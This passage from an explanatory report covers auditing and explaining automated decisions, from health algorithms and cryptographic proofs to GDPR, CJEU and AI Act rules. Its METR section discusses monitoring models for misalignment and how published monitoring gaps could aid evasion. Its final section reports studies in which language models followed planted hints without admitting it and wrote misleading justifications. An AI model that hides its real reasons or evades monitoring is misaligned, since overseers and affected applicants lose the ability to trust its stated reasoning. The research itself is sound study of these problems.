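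Epic responded that hospitals need to tune the model before they use it. Changing the threshold would alter the balance between missed cases and false alarms, but not the AUC, which measures how well the scores rank patients across all thresholds. In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

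The Michigan study covered one hospital, and the model may have done better elsewhere. Any of the other hospitals could have made the same comparison, because they had the necessary records. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, gives the sepsis model as one example of an "accountability vacuum", in which it is unclear who has to validate, monitor and correct a clinical system.

### A health-cost algorithm

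Full access made a bigger difference in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues. American hospitals and insurers used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. The hospital in the study automatically put forward anyone who scored in the top 3 per cent. The researchers had the scores and medical records of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients. They also knew that the developers had trained the algorithm to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year.

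The algorithm had little wrong with it by that target, since black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But the researchers found that black patients at the cut-off had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, and white patients 3.8. Hospitals and insurers had been spending about $1,800 a year less on a black patient than on an equally ill white one, partly because black patients had poorer access to care. The algorithm therefore treated black patients as healthier than they were. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the proportion of black patients among those put forward automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

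The algorithm did not use race as an input, so an auditor who submitted pairs of records differing only in race would have found nothing. An auditor with data on patients' outcomes would also have found nothing if she had used cost, the outcome the developer chose. Obermeyer and his colleagues knew that the algorithm was trained to predict cost, so they could trace the disparity to that target and train other models on the same data to see how a different target changed the results. The developer then reproduced their finding on 3.7 million patients. Working with the researchers, it tried a score that combined predicted cost with predicted health, which reduced the excess illness among black patients, compared with white patients at the same score, by 84 per cent.

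Nobody had to interpret the algorithm's weights to find this out, because the crucial fact was a decision people had made before training began. The developer could have stated that decision in one sentence.

### Proving that a rule was applied without showing it

Statistical audits describe how a model treats groups. A person refused a loan may instead suspect that the lender made up a reason to refuse her or changed the rule after seeing her application. Kroll and colleagues proposed a way for an organisation to prove that it applied the same rule to everyone without revealing the rule.

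The first tool is a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The lender's software combines the rule with a secret random key and computes a short string of characters, which the lender publishes. Nobody can work out the rule from the string. If the lender later reveals the rule and the key, anyone can check that they produce the same string, and in practice the lender cannot find a different rule that would also fit. It has therefore fixed its rule on a known date. For each applicant, it makes three commitments:

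A = commit(rule, k₁)

B = commit(her record, k₂)

C = commit(her result, k₃)

where the k's are the keys. The lender then has to show that applying the rule in A to the record in B gives the result in C, without opening A. It does this with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.

A simple game shows how such a proof is possible. Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours without telling him which is which. He holds them behind his back, swaps them or leaves them as they are, and shows them again. You tell him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, you could only guess, and your chance of being right 20 times in a row would be 0.5^20, or about one in a million. After 20 correct answers he can be confident that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is which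 colour. Proofs about software use much more complex mathematics, but they also give a cheat only a tiny chance of success.

The lender can give the applicant k₂ and k₃ so she can confirm that B and C hold her real record and result. If A is the same for every applicant, they can all see that the lender used the same rule for each of them. If she sues, a court can order the lender to open A, and the lender cannot substitute a more respectable rule.

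Kroll and colleagues applied the idea to the lottery through which the US State Department offers 50,000 visas a year. Programming errors led the department to announce wrong results at first for the 2012 lottery, and some entrants suspected it of favouritism. Publishing the software would not have reassured them, because a program that draws random numbers gives a different result each time, and an official could rerun it until it produced the winners he wanted. In their scheme, the draw would depend partly on a number the department had committed to beforehand and partly on one the entrant supplied, so neither could control the result.

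The proof shows that an organisation applied its rule consistently, but not that the rule is good, as Kroll and colleagues acknowledged. A lender that deducted 20 points from every woman's score could prove that it had followed its rule. Arkansas could have proved that it applied its faulty home-care software to everyone in the same way. An organisation can also prove that its rule has a particular property, for example that changing an applicant's gender would never affect her score. But someone has to choose the right property. The developer of the health-cost algorithm could have proved that changing a patient's race made no difference, and sick black patients would still have missed out.

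The proof also does not show that the record is true or that a loan officer followed the result. And the organisation has to build the system this way from the start.

The computing required has been another obstacle, especially for large neural networks. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that lets a company commit to a language model and prove that each reply came from it. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the team tested it on a model with 400 billion parameters. The one-time commitment to the model took about 39 minutes, and checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) took about 17 seconds. Producing proofs required roughly 72 times as much computing as running the model, and 94 times at the heaviest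 load. That is too much for everyday conversation but might be acceptable for an occasional decision with serious consequences.

FlashProve could also fix a weakness in audits. An outside evaluator normally cannot confirm that a company gives its customers the same model she tested, but she could check this if each reply came with a proof.

### What a decision record has to hold

Most disputes will not involve cryptography, and the reviewer will depend on whatever the organisation wrote down. Cobbe and colleagues stress that it must record what actually happened in each case, because staff and software often depart from the official procedure. For the loan applicant with a score of 620, a useful record might look like this:

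| Item | Invented entry | What a reviewer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | 3.2, in use since 4 March | Whether the lender had tested this version |
| Inputs and their origin | High income, from payslip; debt, from credit agency | Whether the debt is really hers |
| Output and threshold | Score 620; 630 required | Whether the lender had recently raised the threshold |
| Other automatic steps | Fraud check, no effect | Whether a different rule decided the case |
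| Human steps | Officer saw the score and confirmed refusal after 40 seconds | Whether anyone considered her circumstances |
| What followed | Letter sent 3 May; no appeal | Whether she had a chance to object |

Nobody has to understand the model to use these items. With the first four, an engineer can rerun the decision and check whether the result is 620 again. The fifth matters when an organisation claims that a person made the decision and the model only advised.

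A reviewer cannot judge a system from the record of a single decision. Cobbe and colleagues say organisations should also document why they wanted the system, which risks they considered, where the training data came from and how they tested the model. These records would have shown a reviewer that the health-cost algorithm predicted spending. But Cobbe and colleagues warn against recording everything, because irrelevant detail can overwhelm reviewers and a large store of personal information is dangerous if it leaks or attracts police interest.

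The deployer often does not have this information. Jankov and Piernot (2026), in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, point out that a decision may pass through several companies, including the software provider, the cloud provider and the developer of the underlying model. The deployer's logs often contain only the AI service's inputs and outputs, not the model version, the instructions given to it, the documents it retrieved, the thresholds or any processing afterwards. Suppliers also update their models, so a system may behave differently after the lender has tested it. If the lender refused one applicant in May and approved an identical one in October, it might be unable to say what had changed.

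Houston's school district similarly could not check the teacher ratings it had bought. Cobbe and colleagues recommend that, before signing a contract, buyers secure the right to audit their suppliers or to compel them to provide information. A large hospital group may be able to insist on this, but a small lender renting a model from one of the biggest technology companies probably has to accept the standard terms.

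### Auditors who need the company's permission

ProPublica could use public records, and the Michigan researchers could use their own hospital's records. Auditors of the most advanced AI models usually depend on the developer for access, and the developer may also control what the auditors can publish.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the company's argument that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. The review, published in October, was fairly brief and relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

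Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the internal report that Anthropic had left out of the public one led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider with only the public report would have had no way to know that they were too optimistic about the monitoring.

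A company can have good reasons to withhold such material, because a published list of gaps in a monitoring system could help people or models evade it. An auditor who sees both the full and redacted versions can at least judge whether the omissions are misleading. METR (2025) did this for an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and found the redactions justified on balance.

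Giving an auditor more access does not always give the public more information. In November 2026 METR published two reviews for which Anthropic had shared extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know how much the findings rely on evidence they cannot see, but they cannot check the reasoning.

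### New York City's hiring audits

Even a sound audit achieves little unless someone acts on it. The developer of the health-cost algorithm chose to cooperate. ProPublica's findings led the Wisconsin court to require a written caution about COMPAS, but judges kept using the scores.

New York City tried making audits compulsory. Since July 2023 the city has enforced Local Law 144, under which employers that use automated tools to screen candidates must commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor does not need to look inside the tool. For each sex and each racial or ethnic group, she calculates

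impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 30 per cent of men and 21 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.70. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. The calculation also uses only the tool's outputs, so it cannot show whether the people selected turn out to be good at the job.

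For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give to candidates. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer has ignored the law, uses no such tool, or has decided that its recruiters rely on the tool too little for the law to apply.

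The city's consumer protection department enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), an audit by the New York State Comptroller's office, found that the department had received only two complaints in two years. Rejected candidates are unlikely to complain about a missing audit if the employer never told them that software had screened their applications. The department also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

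## What the law requires to be explained

New York's hiring law makes employers publish figures about groups, from which a rejected candidate can learn nothing about her own application. Other laws entitle people to information about their own cases. In the European Union, people can demand an explanation of some automated decisions, and in the United States a lender that refuses someone credit has to say why. Depending on the law, a person may be entitled to an account of how the system works, the reasons for one decision, or a description of the system's part in it.

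### The dispute over the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, was adopted in 2016 and took effect in May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Articles 13 to 15 entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

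The GDPR mentions a right to an explanation only in Recital 71, a paragraph of the preamble. Lawyers and computer scientists argued for years over whether that was enough to create such a right.

Goodman and Flaxman (2016), two Oxford researchers, started the argument with *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*. They wrote that the law would effectively let people ask for an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them. They thought the explanation should at least show how the inputs relate to the predictions, so that people could tell which inputs matter most and whether belonging to a minority makes a loan less likely. Fines could reach 20 million euros or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever was greater, and the researchers expected that many companies would have to overhaul their methods.

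One of their examples shows why explaining the model alone may not be enough. They simulated a population in which everyone had a 95 per cent chance of repaying a loan. A cautious lender approved applicants only if the lower end of the model's margin of error for their chance of repayment was above 90 per cent. With 500 people in the data, the lender approved every white applicant but rejected the non-white applicants whenever they made up less than 30 per cent of the population, because it had too few of their records to be confident. To understand the refusal, an applicant would need to know about the lender's 90 per cent rule, which is not part of the model.

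Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017) by distinguishing explanations of how a system works in general from explanations of a specific decision. A credit-scoring company can describe the types of data it uses before it scores anyone, but it can explain how it reached a particular person's score only after scoring them. They argued that the GDPR required only the general kind of explanation, which they called a right to be informed.

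Wachter and her co-authors gave three main arguments that the law contained no binding right to an explanation. First, recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding. Second, the drafting history suggested that the omission was deliberate, because the European Parliament had wanted the right in the binding text and the negotiators left it in the preamble. Third, Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to inform people when collecting their data, before there is any decision to explain. This third argument is weaker for Article 15, which uses the same words but lets people ask for the information at any time, including after a decision against them. Wachter and her co-authors accepted that courts might later read a right to an explanation into the law.

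In *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017), Selbst and Powles argued that Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR already contained the right, whatever it was called. The information has to be meaningful to the person it concerns, who presumably has no technical training, and they proposed to judge it by what it enables her to do. She should at least learn enough to contest the decision and to work out whether she has a discrimination claim. They did not want a fixed rule that companies must list the main factors, since that might exclude useful neural networks that could be explained in another way. But they accepted that organisations could not lawfully use a technology that could not meet the law's requirements.

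The difference matters to the loan applicant in the earlier example, who had a high income and a debt and scored 620 when she needed 630. The lender could satisfy the law on Wachter's reading with a general notice that it scores people on income and debt, but on Selbst and Powles's reading it would have to tell her enough to challenge the decision to refuse her loan.

Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale doubted that either reading would help her much. In *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) they called the relevant provisions a "strange mishmash" that countries might interpret differently. They warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which a right to information gives people the illusion of a remedy. They wanted more use of impact assessments, judicial review and agencies that act on people's behalf, because individual rights leave the work to the person with the least time and expertise.

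### When a credit score counts as a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, first had to decide who must provide the information. The case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned SCHUFA, a German company that supplies lenders with scores predicting whether people will repay. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, whom the court called OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her, it told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the decisions.

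If the court had accepted that last point, OQ would have had nobody to ask for an explanation. Only the lender would have counted as the decision-maker, and it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Houston's teachers had faced the same division between the supplier that calculated their scores and the employer that used them.

In December 2023 the CJEU closed this gap. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks almost always refuse a consumer's loan application when the score is low. Article 22 therefore covers companies like SCHUFA, and it prohibits such scoring unless an exception applies, whether or not the person objects.

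The court did not specify how strongly a lender must rely on a score. A bank that rejects nearly everyone with a low score is clearly covered, but one that approves a third of them after a review might not be. The word "solely" is also unclear, since a company could have an employee approve each refusal to stay outside Article 22. In draft guidelines from 2017, which Selbst and Powles quote, the EU's data protection authorities said that a token gesture does not count and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. An officer who confirms a refusal after 40 seconds would have trouble meeting that standard if the lender had recorded how long the review took.

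### A phone contract for 10 euros a month

The CJEU settled most of the argument about explanations on 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not be relied on to pay.

Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court, claiming that a trade secret protected it from having to say more. It had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand her score. The ruling was final, but the company gave her nothing further, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the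 ruling, decided that the company had met its obligation. CK then sued the city.

The Vienna court that heard this case appointed an expert to say what CK needed. This included the personal data the company had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check the company's answer, the company would also have to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

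There was good reason to check the company's explanation. According to the information CK had received, her credit standing was very good, but the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay 10 euros a month. "Equal weighting" was short and easy to understand, but it apparently did not describe how the company had reached that assessment.

The CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. It reasoned that the information is meant to let people use their rights under Article 22, and that someone who does not understand the reasons for a decision cannot properly contest it. The court also cited Recital 71 to interpret a binding article, not as a rule in its own right. Wachter and her co-authors had therefore been right about the recital's legal status, but the court reached the result that Selbst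 and Powles had argued for, using much the same reasoning.

A company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she should understand how it used them. Dun & Bradstreet would therefore have to explain why its actual assessment differed from the result it had given CK. The court also ruled that a complicated process does not excuse a company from explaining it.

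The CJEU said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough for the person concerned. A company therefore cannot meet its duty to explain by sending her the algorithm or long technical documents, but it also does not automatically have to release the formula. The formula would be useless to most customers, but an expert working for one of them could use it, as in Arkansas.

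The court suggested that the Vienna court could accept a simpler explanation, one that told CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. They did so partly because they believed that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation, and because a counterfactual does not require anyone to explain a system's internal logic. It might be enough to tell the loan applicant that, without the debt, she would have scored 640 and received the loan.

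That sentence would help her get a loan, but it might not meet Selbst and Powles's test, because she could not tell from it whether the lender had also marked her down for her sex or postcode. The court also did not say which counterfactual a company must choose when there are many, so a lender could pick the one that attracts the least suspicion.

### Who sees the trade secrets

Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data where doing so would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that EU law does not allow this blanket exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret, or someone else's personal data, must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see.

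This arrangement is better than the one in the Loomis case, where even the judges never saw the calculation. Someone independent can now compare a company's explanation with what its software does. Still, the person affected has to trust that comparison, and the authority needs staff who can make it. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a blog post on the ruling, called the ruling a first step, since consumers still have no direct right to learn how much each piece of data counted.

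CK's case also supports Edwards and Veale's warning. She won a final judgment in 2019, but more than five years later the CJEU sent the matter back to Vienna, because it interprets the law and does not decide the dispute. Few people would litigate for that long over a phone contract. The ruling mainly benefits later applicants, whose national courts have to follow it.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

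The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains an explicit right to an explanation. Under *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, people can ask the deployer of an AI system to explain the system's role in a decision about them and the main elements of that decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must also have based it on the output of a "high-risk" system of a type listed in Annex III, which includes systems for credit scoring, hiring, education, public benefits, policing and migration. Annex III also lists systems that help run critical infrastructure, but Article 86 does not apply to them.

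Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. A commentary by the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), concluded that Article 86 would add little for decisions the GDPR covers, especially after the SCHUFA ruling. It could matter more when a person decides with a system's help. The commentary gives the example of software that selects people for officials to investigate for fraud, much as the Dutch tax authority's model did with parents claiming childcare allowance. The GDPR right often does not cover such cases, because the officials investigate and decide for themselves.

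AlgoSoc also warned that deployers could avoid the duty by arguing that a listed system is not high-risk, for example because it only performs a preparatory task. But the act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people, so a program that scores applicants would not qualify for this exemption, though one that sorts documents might.

The right in Article 86 took effect before the rules that determine which systems it covers. It has applied since 2 August 2026, the general starting date in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. But in July 2026 the European Parliament and Council adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk. They cited delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

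A loan applicant apparently cannot use Article 86 against a lender before December 2027. She might argue that she can use it now because Annex III already lists credit scoring, but the lender would reply that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. Article 111, which the July regulation also amended, seems to support the lender. It says that the act applies to operators (including deployers) of high-risk systems already on the market or in use before the classification date only if those systems undergo significant design changes from that date.

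The same provision could weaken the right for much longer. If a bank starts using a credit model in 2027 and never significantly changes its design, it could claim that it still owes no explanation under Article 86 in 2030. The regulation's preamble extends the exemption to further copies of the same type and model. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A court might still decide that the exemption does not cover explanations, because it was meant to spare companies from redesigning old products and explaining a decision requires no redesign. The GDPR right remains available wherever its conditions are met.

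The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the reasoning in CK's case should also apply to Article 86, because both provisions call for something "meaningful" and both are meant to help people use their other rights. It wants official guidelines under which deployers would explain decisions without being asked and promptly give reasons if they refuse to explain one. It fears that the right will otherwise be a formality. BEUC lobbied for Article 86, and its reading is generous. The two provisions may have a similar purpose, but describing a system's role differs from explaining its logic. A bank could truthfully say that the score was decisive and the debt was the main element without describing how the model combines the two.

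The GDPR may change as well. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would also clarify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would make it easier for lenders to automate refusals, though applicants could still contest them. The July 2026 regulation amended the AI Act but did not make this change to the GDPR.

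### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. Ghahramani had this kind of duty in mind when he told Castelvecchi that banks must explain refusals. The duty applies whether a person or a machine made the decision, so lenders cannot avoid it by adding a human reviewer, and applicants do not have to show that a score decided the outcome.

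Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give the specific, principal reasons for denying credit. A lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score or did not meet its internal standards. The official commentary says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and that a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone. A lender can therefore give "length of residence" as a reason without saying whether the applicant had lived at their address for too short a time or how much longer would have been enough.

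The commentary allows more than one way of choosing the principal reasons. A lender that uses a points system may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. Suppose a lender requires 125 points:

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 50 | 55 | 50 |
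| Debt | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 45 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 130 | 130 |

She lost the most points on her credit history (15) when compared with applicants who just passed, but on her debt (20) when compared with all applicants. With only three factors, the letter would probably mention both, but with 50 factors and room for four, the choice of comparison could determine which reasons she is given. Shapley values are affected by the same choice of baseline, and it arises here even with a formula that anyone could read.

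In a May 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, said that lenders may not use an algorithm so complex that they cannot give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit. It noted that some lenders rely on post-hoc explanations, and warned that they must be able to check that these are accurate, which may be impossible with less interpretable models. In a second circular, in September 2023, it added that lenders could not simply tick the nearest reason on its sample form. For example, if a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where she shopped, "purchasing history" would be too vague.

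The circulars set out the bureau's interpretation of existing law and did not create the duty to give specific reasons. If the bureau withdrew them, lenders would still have that duty but would lose a clear statement of how it applies to complex models. A lender might then find it easier to argue that a rough approximation is specific enough.

### California and Colorado

California is extending explanation requirements beyond credit through regulations that its privacy agency completed in 2025. The rules cover automated technology used for significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing, education, jobs and health care. Businesses already using it for these decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must tell people about the technology beforehand and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. On request, they must explain the logic that produced the output about the person,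 what the outcome was and how they used the output to reach it.

The rules apply only if a business makes the decision without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved if she knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Businesses may also leave trade secrets out of their answers, whereas in Europe an authority or a court decides what they can withhold. California's privacy law exempts personal information covered by federal financial-privacy law, so many people who apply for bank loans will gain little from the new rules and will still depend on Regulation B.

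Colorado's rules are due to take effect on the same date, after the legislature postponed the original start date of February 2026. As passed in 2024, the state's AI act required a deployer to give the principal reasons for an adverse decision, including how and to what degree a high-risk system had contributed to it. People could also correct wrong data and appeal the decision, with human review where technically feasible. That version combined the reasons American lenders have long had to give with the explanation of the system's role that Article 86 requires.

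### What an opaque model can supply

The main laws differ in the decisions they cover as well as in what they make a company explain:

| Law | Decisions covered | What the person can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Automated decisions with significant effects, including a score on which a lender draws strongly | How the company used her data to reach the result |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decisions based on a listed high-risk system, even if a person makes them | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
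| US credit law | Refusals of credit by a person or a machine | The principal reasons |
| California's rules | Significant decisions without human involvement | The logic, the outcome and how the business used the output |

A system's role is the easiest of these to explain, because the lender only needs adequate records of how it reached the decision, and nobody has to understand the model.

The logic is harder to explain. A lender that uses a large neural network can say which data went in, where they came from, what it trained the network to predict and what score it required. These facts may be the most important, as they were for the health-cost algorithm. But the lender cannot explain the principles the network used to combine the data, because it does not know them. The CJEU has said that complexity does not excuse a company from giving an explanation, but it also accepts explanations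 that leave out the inner workings. How much a company must say about a network it does not understand will depend on how much national courts think a person needs to know to contest a decision.

An opaque model does not supply the reasons for a single decision either, so the lender needs a post-hoc explanation. If the lender tells the applicant that she would have received the loan without her debt, it can run the model on her record with the debt removed and confirm that the score is 640. This check works even if no one understands the model. But if the lender names her debt as the principal reason, no single run can confirm this, because the answer depends on the baseline used for comparison. The European option of saying what would have changed the result therefore suits opaque models better than the American duty to rank reasons, though it may tell the applicant less about why she was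 refused.

Even a true counterfactual can fail to meet the legal standard. If a model uses thousands of inputs, the smallest change that reverses a refusal might be slight adjustments to 60 of them. No applicant could act on that, and it would hardly count as concise and intelligible. The lender could search for a change to fewer inputs. If it found none that the applicant could understand, and had no other accurate way to explain the result, it would have to use a different model for that decision.

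## Language models and the reasons they give for their answers

The networks in Castelvecchi's feature produced a label or a steering direction, and nobody could ask them why. A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in enormous quantities of text. A lender can now ask such a model why it recommended refusing a loan, and put the answer in the refusal letter. The answer is in fluent English and reads like the reasons Mallat's doctor gives for a diagnosis. But the model generates it in the same way as all its other text, and developers train models partly on answers that people rate highly, which rewards a convincing explanation whether or not it reflects how the model reached its recommendation.

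### Reasons written before and after the answer

Suppose the lender gives a language model the record of the applicant with a high income and a debt, and the model answers only "refuse". When the lender asks why, the model's input includes both the record and the verdict, which are enough to compose a plausible justification. Another model that played no part in the decision could compose the same one. This is a post-hoc explanation, and unlike those from LIME and SHAP, it isn't based on running the model on altered records. If the stated reason is the debt, the lender can test it by deleting the debt from the record and running the model again several times.

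A chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, is more likely to be part of what causes the answer than an explanation written afterwards. The model produces one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. When it works through a long multiplication, the later steps can use the earlier results. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. But a chain of thought may still have little effect on the answer, because the network's answer may be almost fixed before it writes the first word, and the reasoning may just be an argument that leads to it.

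In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's answers depend on the reasoning it writes out. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it, and then had the model answer. If the answer stays the same when most of the reasoning is gone, the model probably did not rely on it much. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes in its review of such work that faithfulness depends on the task and on how the reasoning is structured, as well as on the model.

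Miles Turpin and colleagues used a different trick the same year, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They showed models a few worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) for new questions and wrote arguments for it. Of 426 explanations for answers biased by such tricks, only one mentioned the bias.

Models also rationalise their answers when the prompt isn't designed to mislead them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that were asked separately "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". Sometimes a model answered yes to both and gave a coherent-looking argument each time. Something other than the argument, such as a leaning towards "yes", must have influenced the answers. The rate was 13 per cent for GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, but only 0.04 per cent for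 Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned first.

### Planted hints

The best-known measurement is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic. They took multiple-choice questions from two standard tests, one of general knowledge and one of graduate-level science. A model answered each question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint that pointed to a particular option. They used six kinds of hint. One was a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was C. Another put the answer in what looked like the code for scoring the test. A third was a statement that the user had obtained the answer through unauthorised access to a computer system.

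The researchers kept only the cases in which the model had first chosen a different option and switched to the hinted one. They then checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged using the hint. Since models sometimes change their answers at random, the researchers also estimated what share of these switches the hint had caused:

α = 1 − q / ((n − 2) p)

Here n is the number of options, and p and q are the rates at which the model switches to the hinted option and to any other option. Suppose that out of 1,000 four-option questions, the model switches to the hinted answer on 300 and to one of the other two on 40. Random switching should favour no option, so about 20 of the 300 switches were probably random too, and α is 280/300, or 0.93. If the chain of thought mentions the hint in 70 of the 300 cases, the raw rate is 70/300, or 23.3 per cent, and the corrected rate is 70/280, or 25 per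 cent.

That is also the real figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged over the six kinds of hint. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, mentioned the hint 39 per cent of the time. For the hint about unauthorised access, the rates were 41 per cent for Claude and 19 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Claude's chains of thought were longer on average when they left out the hint than when they included it, so lack of space does not explain the omissions.

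Chen and colleagues then found that rewarding Claude for correct answers to hard problems made its reasoning more faithful at first, but faithfulness levelled off at 28 per cent on the general-knowledge questions and 20 per cent on the science questions. In another experiment, they rewarded a model for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. It learned to follow the hints on more than 99 per cent of questions, but in five of the six set-ups it mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time. It often wrote an elaborate case for the wrong answer instead.

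*Lie to Me* repeated the basic test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so researchers can read all of the reasoning. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The rate at which models acknowledged hints ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent.

Those figures can't safely be compared with Anthropic's, although they look much better. Richard Young (2026), in *Measuring faithfulness depends on how you measure*, had three automatic classifiers judge the same 10,276 chains of thought from cases where a hint had influenced the answer. One searched for key phrases, one combined that search with a language model, and the third was a language model acting as judge. Young concluded that faithfulness is not an objective property that a single percentage can express. Somebody has to decide, for instance,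 whether "the professor says C, but let me check" admits to using the hint or only mentions it.

Which text the reader sees also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the reasoning with the final answer in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint, and found that the hint could appear in the reasoning but not in the answer. An applicant would usually receive only the answer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google show users only a summary of their newest models' reasoning, so an outsider who runs the hint test on these models is partly testing the summary.

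### What an unmentioned hint shows

When a model switches to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, its chain of thought does not fully explain why it gave that answer. This is a serious problem for a lender that copies the model's reasoning into a refusal letter. If the "hint" were the applicant's sex, the letter would omit the fact that made the refusal unlawful.

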